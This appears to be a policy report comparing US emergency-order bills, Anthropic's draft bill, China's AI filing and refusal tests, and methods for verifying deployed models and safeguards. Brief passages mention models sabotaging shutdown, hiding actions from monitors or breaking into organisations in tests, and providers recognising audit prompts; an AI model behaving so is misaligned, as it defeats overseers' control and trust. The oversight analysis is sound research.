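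Before acting, the secretary must give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A provisional order then takes effect immediately and lapses within 45 days. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the department, which bears the burden of justifying the order, has 30 days to decide. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

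Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, including any repair that could remove the danger. Once the company meets those conditions, the secretary must lift the order, a guarantee Anthropic did not have in June.

The company has the least recourse in the first 45 days, when courts can review the order only on constitutional grounds. After that, a federal court in Washington can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeys one could go to prison for ten years.

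The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration that cited a lesser danger could argue that it was still free to use export law, without the deadlines or the hearing.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the bill's threshold for covering a model as 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. Officials could raise that number but not lower it, so they could not extend the law to a dangerous model that a developer had trained with fewer operations.

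### Known weaknesses that are not yet emergencies

For less urgent problems, the FRONTIER Act relies on outside verifiers. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate, and recommend fixes.

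The company must describe its response within 14 days, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether it is adequate. But the penalties in this part of the bill, up to $1 million a day, are for offences such as withholding access or failing to report. They do not cover a company that responds on time but doesn't fix the weakness. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools for getting companies to fix such weaknesses early.

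The government could also enforce a company's own safety policy. Large developers would have to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a plan for managing catastrophic risks. If a company broke a promise in its framework, the US attorney general could ask a court to order compliance. This could work much like a binding commitment, but the company would write the framework and could amend it if it published a justification within 30 days. The government could rely on this power only if its minimum requirements for frameworks were specific.

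### Orders after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act sets out the most explicit range of measures short of a shutdown. The homeland security secretary could order a company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident, from suspending one account to shutting the model down. Officials writing the rules would also have to consider requiring companies to build controls in advance for slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", and the steps closely resemble those that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023.

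The secretary could use the power only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended behaviour by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds require no injury, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A broad reading of the last kind could include an AI agent that cheats on a customer's task.

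The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", so break-ins like those in 2026 would raise the same dispute as they do under the EU's research exemptions.

An order has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and the request fails if the secretary does not answer within five days. The company also has 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Under this bill the company has to get a restriction lifted, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the government has to keep justifying it. A company that disobeys an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

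### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft AI safety bill on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The expected harm would have to be more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

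To block a release, the Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). No other agency could suspend the model. Evaluators would register with Commerce and could take payment from the company they examined, as long as the payment did not affect their independence. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

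The FRONTIER Act, which safety advocates prefer, uses the same two figures as thresholds and also requires the danger to be imminent. TechSpot's mocking objection that a model threatening 49 lives and $999 million would escape therefore applies to both bills. The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Its list of causes is somewhat longer, but the important differences concern the evaluators and who makes the decision.

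Shakeel Hashim objected in the newsletter Transformer that the draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and that it makes blocking a model much harder. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

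Bullock's objection is strong because the company chooses and pays its evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would at least let the government revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair.

The arguments over whether a judge must approve a block first are more evenly balanced. If Commerce has to win in court first, the public is at risk while the case is pending, although judges can issue temporary orders quickly. If the secretary can act first, a mistaken block would harm the company, possibly for 45 days. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer, but so would any company that had lost two products in one afternoon. A judge's approval would also make a block easier to defend politically, which might make officials more willing to seek a block.

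An earlier version of Obernolte and Trahan's bill relied on courts too. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes how a state or federal attorney general would have asked a court to block deployment after a verifier found a model too dangerous. In the July text, the sponsors instead gave the first decision to the commerce secretary.

Anthropic replied that the draft contained "sensible policies" and represented proposals it had advocated since June, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) also reports. The company promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, saying the wording was "not precise enough". This promise does not address the complaints about evaluators or the court. The FRONTIER Act would itself override new state duties in the same three areas.

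### The Senate's plans

In September, Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a bill. They had published no text by 14 September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill would create a *duty of care*, requiring companies to design their most capable models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court.

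The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, and send government auditors to test its products. Rozen (2026), *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, attributes these terms to a Senate aide and a lobbyist. It was unclear what would count as "reasonable". On the day of that report, President Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign such a bill.

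Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, both Democrats, introduced a separate bill on 24 September. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by 8 October. The maximum penalty for one violation lasting a year would be about $91 million, which the maker of a very profitable model might choose to pay. Over the same period, the maximum would be $3.65 billion for defying a FRONTIER Act order and $7.3 billion under the AI Kill Switch Act.

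Warner had also introduced a narrower bill in July. PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), describes a requirement for companies to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. This would give the government time to look for problems, but the summary mentions no power to delay the release if the government found any.

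Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, presented a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks on 7 October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In September, she had said that meaningful legislation would require national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models can help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons. These tests would supply evidence for an order, but an official or agency would still need the authority to issue it.

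Outside groups asked for more than tests. In a letter of 16 September (ARI, 2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other signatories urged the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

Wheatley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* that members of both parties formed a caucus in November to write AI safety legislation. The new Senate bill that Hashim and colleagues described on 4 December would go further than any of these proposals by barring release without prior approval.

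### A broken filter and no attack

Suppose a company has released a model with a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. Testers discover that the filter fails on requests in rare languages. The company can repair it in three weeks. Nobody appears to have exploited the fault, and there is no sign of a planned attack. The government wants the company to stop answering biology questions from unverified users until the repair is finished and to leave everything else running, but the company refuses.

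Under Anthropic's draft, the government probably could not do anything. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, and it has no evidence of one. The evaluator's 72-hour duty might not apply either, for the same reason. Other agencies could not suspend the model in Commerce's place.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not yet allow the order the government wants, because a faulty filter is not on the Act's list of incidents. If the model later helped somebody kill ten people, the secretary could argue that this was unintended behaviour and order the company to disable the biology answers.

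The result under the FRONTIER Act depends on its definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Under a literal reading, a risk can be present even if no attack is close, because a weapon-maker could find the fault at any time. On that reading, the secretary could offer the company a chance to fix the filter and, if it refused, restrict only the biology answers. The order could last 45 days, longer than the repair needs, but would have to end once the filter worked.

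The company would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless, since nearly every catastrophic risk from a model already on sale is present. A court might well agree, because the bill calls these emergency orders. If it did, the government would have to look for a commitment in the company's published framework that the company had broken. Congress could settle the matter by adding a separate power to order a company to fix a serious weakness by a set date, whether or not an attack is near.

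The Senate negotiators' plan might get the filter repaired without an order. Commerce could demand proof of reasonable care, and the company would struggle to explain why it was leaving a known fault unrepaired. If the company still refused to fix it, the only stronger measure in the reported terms is a block, which would be excessive for a three-week repair. Schatz and Warner's bill would allow a fine of up to $5.25 million per violation for the full three weeks, but only if the board had already set a standard that the filter failed to meet.

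Now suppose officials learn that a group is trying to use the fault to make a weapon. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have a much better case before a judge, and the FRONTIER Act would clearly allow the narrow order. The AI Kill Switch Act would still allow no order until an incident on its list had occurred.

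## China's filing system as repeated conditional approval

Since 2023, China's government has in practice approved AI models before release, through a procedure it officially calls filing. The US Congress is still debating whether to introduce government approval. If a model falls short, the Chinese regulator normally sends it back, and the developer corrects and resubmits it.

### Who must file

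China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Seven agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them in July 2023. The measures do not cover research or a company's internal use, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) points out.

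Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Officials read that phrase broadly, to cover more than political forums. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024. They reported that the requirement generally applies to every chatbot or image generator open to the public, and perhaps to some products that only businesses use.

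A Chinese filing is usually just a record. Companies and individuals file construction projects, published books and the colour of their cars. The 2023 measures borrow their filing procedure from a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which gave companies ten working days after launch to file. On paper, a company could therefore launch before filing.

Officials reversed that default without changing the text. Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, found that they withheld acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe, which made the process "more like a licensing regime". Lawyers now describe two parallel systems, the original algorithm filing, which is largely a formality, and a second filing for large models, which involves repeated testing. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice started first and that formal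 law-making may follow later.

### From self-assessment to publication

A full filing for a large model typically goes through these steps:

1. The company assesses its own model or pays an outside firm to do it. Under the 2024 technical rules, the people responsible for the company, the assessment and its legal part must all sign an in-house report.
2. It submits the report to the CAC's provincial office, along with its service agreement, the rules for its data labellers, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
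3. It gives the provincial office accounts on the unreleased model, so that officials or their contractors can test it.
4. If the answers are not acceptable, the company adjusts the model and the office tests it again. This can happen several times.
5. The provincial office forwards the application to the national regulator for final approval, according to a press report quoted in Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*.
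6. The CAC adds the service to a public list, with a filing number.

Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said that the offices only pass the documents on. Practice may differ between provinces.

A company that builds on someone else's filed model can use an easier process called registration. For example, a travel agency might add a chatbot to its app by connecting to a filed model. The agency registers the chatbot with the local internet regulator, which issues a launch number, as AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* explains. The regulator has less to check because it has already tested the model.

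The 2024 technical rules required a company building a public service on another firm's foundation model to choose a filed one. This requirement also gives model developers a commercial reason to file, because a developer that skipped filing would lose those customers as well as its own users.

### The test

At first, companies and officials worked out informally what counted as safe enough. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, then set tests and pass marks in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, has covered the same subject since 1 November 2025 and keeps the main thresholds.

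| What the test measures | Smallest permitted question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to risky questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 percent safe |
| Refusal of questions the model must not answer | 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Refusal of questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

An answer is safe if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting terrorism or promoting pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and five are commercial violations such as infringing copyright. Seven concern other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in services such as medicine or finance, where mistakes have serious consequences.

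The test in the third row of the table prevents a company from passing by blocking every sensitive topic. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model must answer nearly all of them. The company must also have people check a random sample of at least 4,000 items from its training data, and they must find at least 96 percent free of illegal or harmful content.

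Companies seem to prepare far more than the minimum. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported that the CAC required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. It also required 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

### A model that goes back twice

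The following figures are invented. A company's new chatbot gives safe answers to 930 of 1,000 risky questions and refuses 294 of the 300 questions it must not answer. It passes both tests, but it also refuses 36 of the 300 questions it should answer (12 percent) because its keyword filter blocks any mention of certain historical events. The provincial office notices the same problem through its test account and asks the company to fix it.

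The company removes several hundred keywords. The chatbot now refuses only nine of the ordinary questions, or 3 percent, but it refuses only 279 of the 300 forbidden ones, or 93 percent. The pass mark is 285, so the model goes back again. This time the company trains the model itself to tell the two kinds of question apart and relies less on keywords. The chatbot then refuses 288 forbidden questions and 12 ordinary ones, passes all three tests, and moves on to the national regulator.

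Each rejection works as a hold point. The regulator has not refused the product outright, but the company has paid for each repair and earned nothing from the product in China in the meantime.

A chatbot can pass by luck when the sample is small. One that would refuse 93 percent of all forbidden questions has about a one in ten chance of refusing at least 285 in a random sample of 300. A company that kept drawing new samples would eventually get a passing result without improving the model, which is a good reason for the regulator to run its own tests.

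Companies can also train for the test. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on agencies that coach companies to pass. The standard calls for companies to update their questions at least monthly, but a model may still learn to handle familiar wording and fail when a user phrases the same request differently.

The consequences of failing one requirement are not entirely clear. Under the 2024 rules, a company could report that it had only partly met the requirements and describe its plan for meeting the rest. Under the 2025 standard, an item is "non-compliant" unless the company achieves every required result for it. The regulator can use both documents as a reference for its decision, but neither obliges it to reject a model that misses a threshold.

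### Filings and the missing failures

| Period | Full filings completed | Lighter registrations completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | Included in the next row |
| 2024 | 238 | 105 by the end of the year |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 520 |
| Total | 1,245 | 955 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) and Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. Those for 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*. The 2026 row is the totals minus the figures for earlier years.

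In September and October 2026, 133 services completed a full filing, or about two a day. The provinces share the work, and many of these services are probably minor products that need less scrutiny than a frontier model. Even so, no other government considered here reviews so many AI services before launch.

Beijing officials announced in February 2026 that individual guidance for companies had cut the city's average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By then, companies in the city had filed 216 models, more than in any other part of the country. Two months is shorter than the average clock stop for a European medicine. But a few cases could still take much longer than the average, and Bit Wise thinks some companies may spend a long time in repeated correction and retesting.

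Nobody outside the government can calculate a pass rate, because the CAC publishes only completed filings. The best available clue is an estimate by the Chinese news outlet 36kr, cited by Bit Wise. In May 2024, 36kr counted 305 large models in China, of which only about 45 percent had completed a filing, leaving roughly 168 without one. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned a public launch. Some of the other developers may have been waiting for an answer, and others may have given up or sold only to businesses.

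The rising totals are therefore hard to interpret. Singer and Sheehan treat the faster approvals as a sign that officials have grown more confident they can control models' output. The number of approvals would also rise if officials had lowered their standards or if more companies had applied.

### After launch

Once a service is public, its provider must display the name of the filed model and its filing or launch number. Users and officials can then check whether an app went through the process.

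Providers can still change a model after filing. The 2025 standard requires them to monitor the service, fix problems promptly and repeat their in-house assessment after every important update, but they decide which updates are important. Bit Wise also reports that the CAC stays in contact with providers after launch, similar to how it supervises social media.

If a provider breaks the rules, the Interim Measures allow the authorities to warn it, criticise it publicly or order a correction by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the correction or the breach is serious. More serious offences come under other laws. In January 2026 a court heard the appeal in China's first case of an AI service provider convicted over pornographic content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree.

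Regulators also run campaigns against many products at once. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, they dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that had broken the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree's July bulletin. By the end of June, fewer than 1,600 services had completed a filing or registration. Some of the 14,000 may have been filed services that later broke the rules, but most cannot have been, so many products had reached the public without going through the process. The system probably works best on big companies because they cannot launch products unnoticed.

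The rules have also expanded since 2025:

- Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's hidden data.
- An amended Cybersecurity Law, which gives AI governance a firmer legal basis, came into force in January 2026.
- In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI companions that offer sustained emotional interaction, according to the University of Cologne. They took effect in July.
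- In July, China's economic planning agency called for faster work on a general AI law.

The existing filing system now covers new kinds of product. The September and October filings included one AI companion and three services that run on the phone itself. In November Apple completed a filing to extend its Apple Intelligence features to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

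The 2025 standard has special rules for models that run on a user's device, where the provider cannot fix problems by changing software on its own servers. The device must screen the model's answers, keep safety logs, and download new keywords and security patches when it connects to the internet. This partly solves the recall problem, because the provider can still repair copies on users' devices, but only if it built the update system and users leave it in place.

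### Licensing, or help for industry

Scholars disagree about how strict the system is. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, stresses that many companies only have to register their assessments with local offices and do not need a licence. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Zhang argues that the measures do little to protect the public and mainly help the industry, by signalling state support for AI and coordinating its developers. Sheehan and Bit Wise emphasise that regulators can test a model early and keep it off the market.

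These views can be reconciled, because Zhang is right about the written rules and Sheehan's account better describes what happened to companies that wanted to launch a chatbot. A process can give officials the power of a licensing agency but protect the public from very little if they use it mostly to check political content. Singer and Sheehan report that the CAC's specialised teams focused on whether models gave suitable answers to politically sensitive questions.

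The University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang* summarises her further concern that China is promoting AI without adequate precautions, and that its leaders may recognise a serious harm too late to reverse it. A filing system would not prevent this if local offices tested only for problems the leadership already cared about.

### Why companies comply

The Chinese system is good evidence that a government can make repeated correction of AI routine. Withholding a filing number does little harm to the agency and a great deal to the company, so *C* in the simple model of credibility is low.

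The regulator also learns from repeated filings. In an early meeting about algorithms, CAC officials understood so little of the technical detail that staff from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had to explain it with metaphors. Through the filings, officials learned which information was useful and which changes were technically possible. Developers including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek also helped to draft the 2025 standard. Their involvement probably made the tests more practical, but it also gave them a chance to keep the pass marks easy to reach.

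But a low *C* partly reflects China's political system. Between 2020 and 2022 the government stopped the finance company Ant Group's stock market launch, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and destroyed most of the for-profit tutoring industry. An AI company that remembers this has a strong reason to make the requested changes and very little reason to sue. A regulator in Brussels or Washington could copy the filing steps, but it would not gain the Chinese government's power over companies and would have to defend a long delay in court.

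Even in China, officials cannot be as strict as they like. The first draft of the measures, in April 2023, would have required all training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have achieved. The government softened the draft within three months, after scholars objected and companies such as Baidu lobbied. China was then in an economic slump, and its AI models lagged behind ChatGPT. Singer and Sheehan see this as part of a cycle in which the government tightens control when it feels technologically strong and relaxes it when it feels weak.

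The CAC does not publish its reasons for sending a model back, so its delays are as hard for outsiders to interpret as China's stopped merger reviews.

### Severe risks

The 2024 technical rules advise providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But the rules attach no test or pass mark to this advice on catastrophic dangers. The main text of the 2025 standard omits the advice, and the 31 risks don't explicitly include these dangers. Instructions for making a weapon might count as illegal content or a threat to health, but the standard doesn't require any test questions about them.

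Adding weapons questions to the existing test would achieve little, because the pass mark is an average. Some of the 31 risks require only 20 of the 2,000 questions, so a model could answer all 20 unsafely and lose one percentage point. A model that gave harmful answers to one risky question in ten could still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, but a single usable answer about a biological weapon could be a disaster. The regulator would need a separate, much stricter pass mark for weapons questions, and testers who knew enough biology to apply it.

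The government has shown some interest in these dangers outside the filing system. Singer and Sheehan describe a warning by President Xi about unprecedented risks, voluntary safety commitments by 16 Chinese companies, and a new association that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Officials could add severe-risk tests to the filing process fairly quickly, because developers already hand over their models before launch. According to Bit Wise, a system with this power could become a formidable way to govern frontier AI.

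The filing system would still miss some places where a dangerous model might be used. A company that runs a powerful model only for its own staff does not have to file, so the measures would not cover internal tests like those in which American models broke into other organisations. The measures also do not cover services offered only abroad, and Bit Wise suggests some companies may launch overseas while waiting for approval at home.

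The measures apply less clearly to open weights. They regulate services to the public, and a developer that only publishes model weights for download is arguably not providing one. If the developer also runs a chatbot in China, it must file the chatbot, but the test covers the answers Chinese users see, with the developer's filters in place. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters.

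## Verifying that conditions on a model are being met

China's regulators test a model before they issue its filing number, but afterwards the provider decides which updates are important enough for a new assessment. Conditions on AI models in other countries have the same weakness, because they protect the public only while somebody can notice that the company has stopped meeting them. Even when Microsoft failed to show millions of people a browser choice screen it had committed to display, the breach went undiscovered for more than a year.

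| What the condition concerns | Evidence | Who can collect it | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model answers customers | A statistical comparison with a trusted copy | Anyone, if the weights are public; otherwise someone with a copy from the provider | The provider recognises the test, or swaps the model later |
| Whether a safeguard is on and works | Attempts to get past it | Government testers, hired experts, and researchers if the terms of service allow it | The testers miss a technique, or the safeguard changes after the test |
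| Who has access | Customer records and undercover sign-ups | The provider, an auditor or the regulator | An approved customer resells access |
| How the company uses the model internally | Logs, documents and interviews | Employees, or an outsider whom the company or the law lets in | The logs are incomplete, or don't reveal what the model was doing |
| Whether the weights are secure | Security audits and staged thefts | An auditor or a government security agency | A real thief is more skilled than the testers |

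### Which model answers customers

A company can save money by secretly serving a smaller model, or by *quantizing* the approved one (storing its weights as less precise numbers). Either change can make the original safety tests irrelevant, and a customer reading a few answers would probably not notice.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a statistical test for whether a service is running the same model as a trusted copy. The tester sends about 25 prompts to both and collects around ten answers per prompt from each. The test compares the answers character by character or word by word. If answers from the service match those from the copy less often than answers from the same source match each other, the service is probably running a different model.

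In simulations, the test caught a typical alteration 77 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues used it on nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per check, and found that 11 of the 31 services differed from the weights Meta had published. At the 5 percent false-alarm rate used in the simulations, the test would have flagged only one or two by chance. A difference does not prove dishonesty, since a software fault or a hidden watermark can also cause one, but some services were further from the original than an entirely different model would have been.

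Newer tests need much less text. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and the method in *DiFR* (2025) has the tester repeat the provider's random choices on a trusted copy of the model. An honest provider's answer should then match almost exactly. The method detects a heavily quantized model almost perfectly within 300 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that models produce. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents another newer test and tries it on models that were quantized, jailbroken or given extra training.

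All of these tests need a trusted copy, which outsiders don't have for a closed model such as Claude or GPT. But outsiders can still check whether the model has changed since an earlier date. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses prompts to which a model has two almost equally likely first words. With the randomness setting at its minimum, the model switches between the two, and even a tiny change to its weights tends to make it produce only one of them. A check needs only five such prompts, repeated three times each. Hourly monitoring would cost about 52 cents per service per year.

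Chauvin and colleagues followed 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The public change log of one host, Together AI, confirms that one of these changes redirected customers from one Mistral model to an entirely different one. An older method, in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), works only on services that report how likely each word was. It found 37 suspected changes in 189 services over about four months. Two of the companies would not share details when asked.

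These results come mostly from cheap services. Chauvin and colleagues left out those that cost more than 50 cents per million tokens, and their method failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning. A change detector cannot distinguish a harmful alteration from a harmless one. It might also miss that a provider had switched off a separate filter for dangerous requests, because the test prompts are harmless and would pass the filter anyway.

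A dishonest provider has ways to beat any of these tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that recognise test questions and answer them with the right model, or mix answers from two models to blur the result. A regulator should therefore test continually through ordinary customer accounts, with prompts that look like normal use. A provider may also be unaware of a change. Chauvin and colleagues mention faults that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, even though at their worst they affected 16 percent of requests to one model.

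Published safety reports are not enough to verify that a deployed model meets its conditions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers, seven of which published numerical safety results. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering customers was the one in the report. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and some of its results came from other versions. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten releases.

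Six of the nine providers also had terms of service that restricted benchmarking, or restricted competitors' use in ways that could cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight. A regulator with legal powers does not need a provider's permission to test. The European Commission, for example, can demand a model's weights, so it could keep a trusted copy and run the strongest of these tests on a closed model.

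### Proof from hardware or mathematics

A regulator could ask for proof of which model produced an answer, instead of testing the answers themselves. With *attested hardware*, a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, using a key that its manufacturer installed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the customer must trust the manufacturer's keys and software, and that the method works only on certain chips. It does not work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

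Song proposes a mathematical proof that needs no trusted chip. The provider first publishes a coded fingerprint of its weights, hidden instructions and settings. After each answer, it proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation match that fingerprint, without revealing the weights. An ordinary computer can check a proof in about ten milliseconds.

Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than any frontier model, one proof took seven and a half minutes on a graphics processor. At the default setting, a provider could skip almost half the calculation and still pass. Reducing that tolerance to a tenth would make the proof take roughly 6.6 times as much computation. Song considers the default strict enough to catch the usual ways of saving money, such as using a smaller model throughout an answer.

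This first version also does not cover separate filters, so it could prove that the approved model wrote an answer even if the provider had turned off the filter meant to block it. To cover the filter, the provider would have to publish a fingerprint of it too. For now, a regulator can learn more by keeping a copy of the weights and testing against it.

### A safeguard that fails in under 1 percent of cases

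Suppose a regulator requires a filter to fail in fewer than 1 percent of attempts to get dangerous help. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent attempts would be

0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

If a model fails in 1 percent of attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts falls below 5 percent at *n* = 299, close to the 300 given by the 3/*n* rule of thumb for staged release. After 299 attempts without a failure, the regulator can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

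The test can easily reject good filters. A filter that fails in 0.5 percent of cases meets the condition but has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 attempts without a failure. Allowing one or two failures makes the test fairer but requires more attempts.

| Failures allowed | Attempts needed | Chance that a filter failing 1% of the time passes | Chance at 0.5% | Chance at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
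| 0 | 299 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

A provider that wants to pass reliably therefore has to build a filter several times better than the condition requires. As with China's filing tests, the regulator must also set the number of attempts in advance, so that a provider cannot pass just by retaking the test.

The attempts must also be independent. If testers try ten wordings of each of 30 techniques, they make 300 attempts. But if the filter responds the same way to all ten wordings of a technique, the test has only 30 independent attempts, and even if the filter blocks them all, its failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent.

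If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 299 attempts, as many as in the sample that reassures the regulator, has a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also don't choose their requests at random. One who finds a technique that works can reuse and publish it, so the failure rate for that technique may be close to 100 percent. A high score against a known technique, such as the score Anthropic reports for Fable 5's new classifier, does not show that the safeguard will stop a new one.

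For this reason, government testers search for new techniques. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave American and British government testers early versions of its filters, unprotected versions of the model, and the filters' internal scores, and explained how the filters worked. The testers found weaknesses before and after release, one of which led Anthropic to redesign part of the system. This account of the method is encouraging, but it comes from the company, which chose to cooperate.

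The effort needed to bypass a model's safeguards may be a better measure than their failure rate. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that in December 2025, every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed. But the time its experts needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours from one generation of models to the next, about a 40-fold improvement. A regulator could require a filter to withstand a named team for 100 hours. The result would depend on the team's skill and would need updating as attackers automated their search, but it would describe the danger more closely than a percentage.

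A test of a model's filters doesn't cover changes the provider makes afterwards. Providers change filters, hidden instructions and the routing of requests without renaming the model, and all nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample applied their content policies to the whole service rather than to a particular version. The same model may also have different filters on different websites. For example, Microsoft adds filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own developer service does not have.

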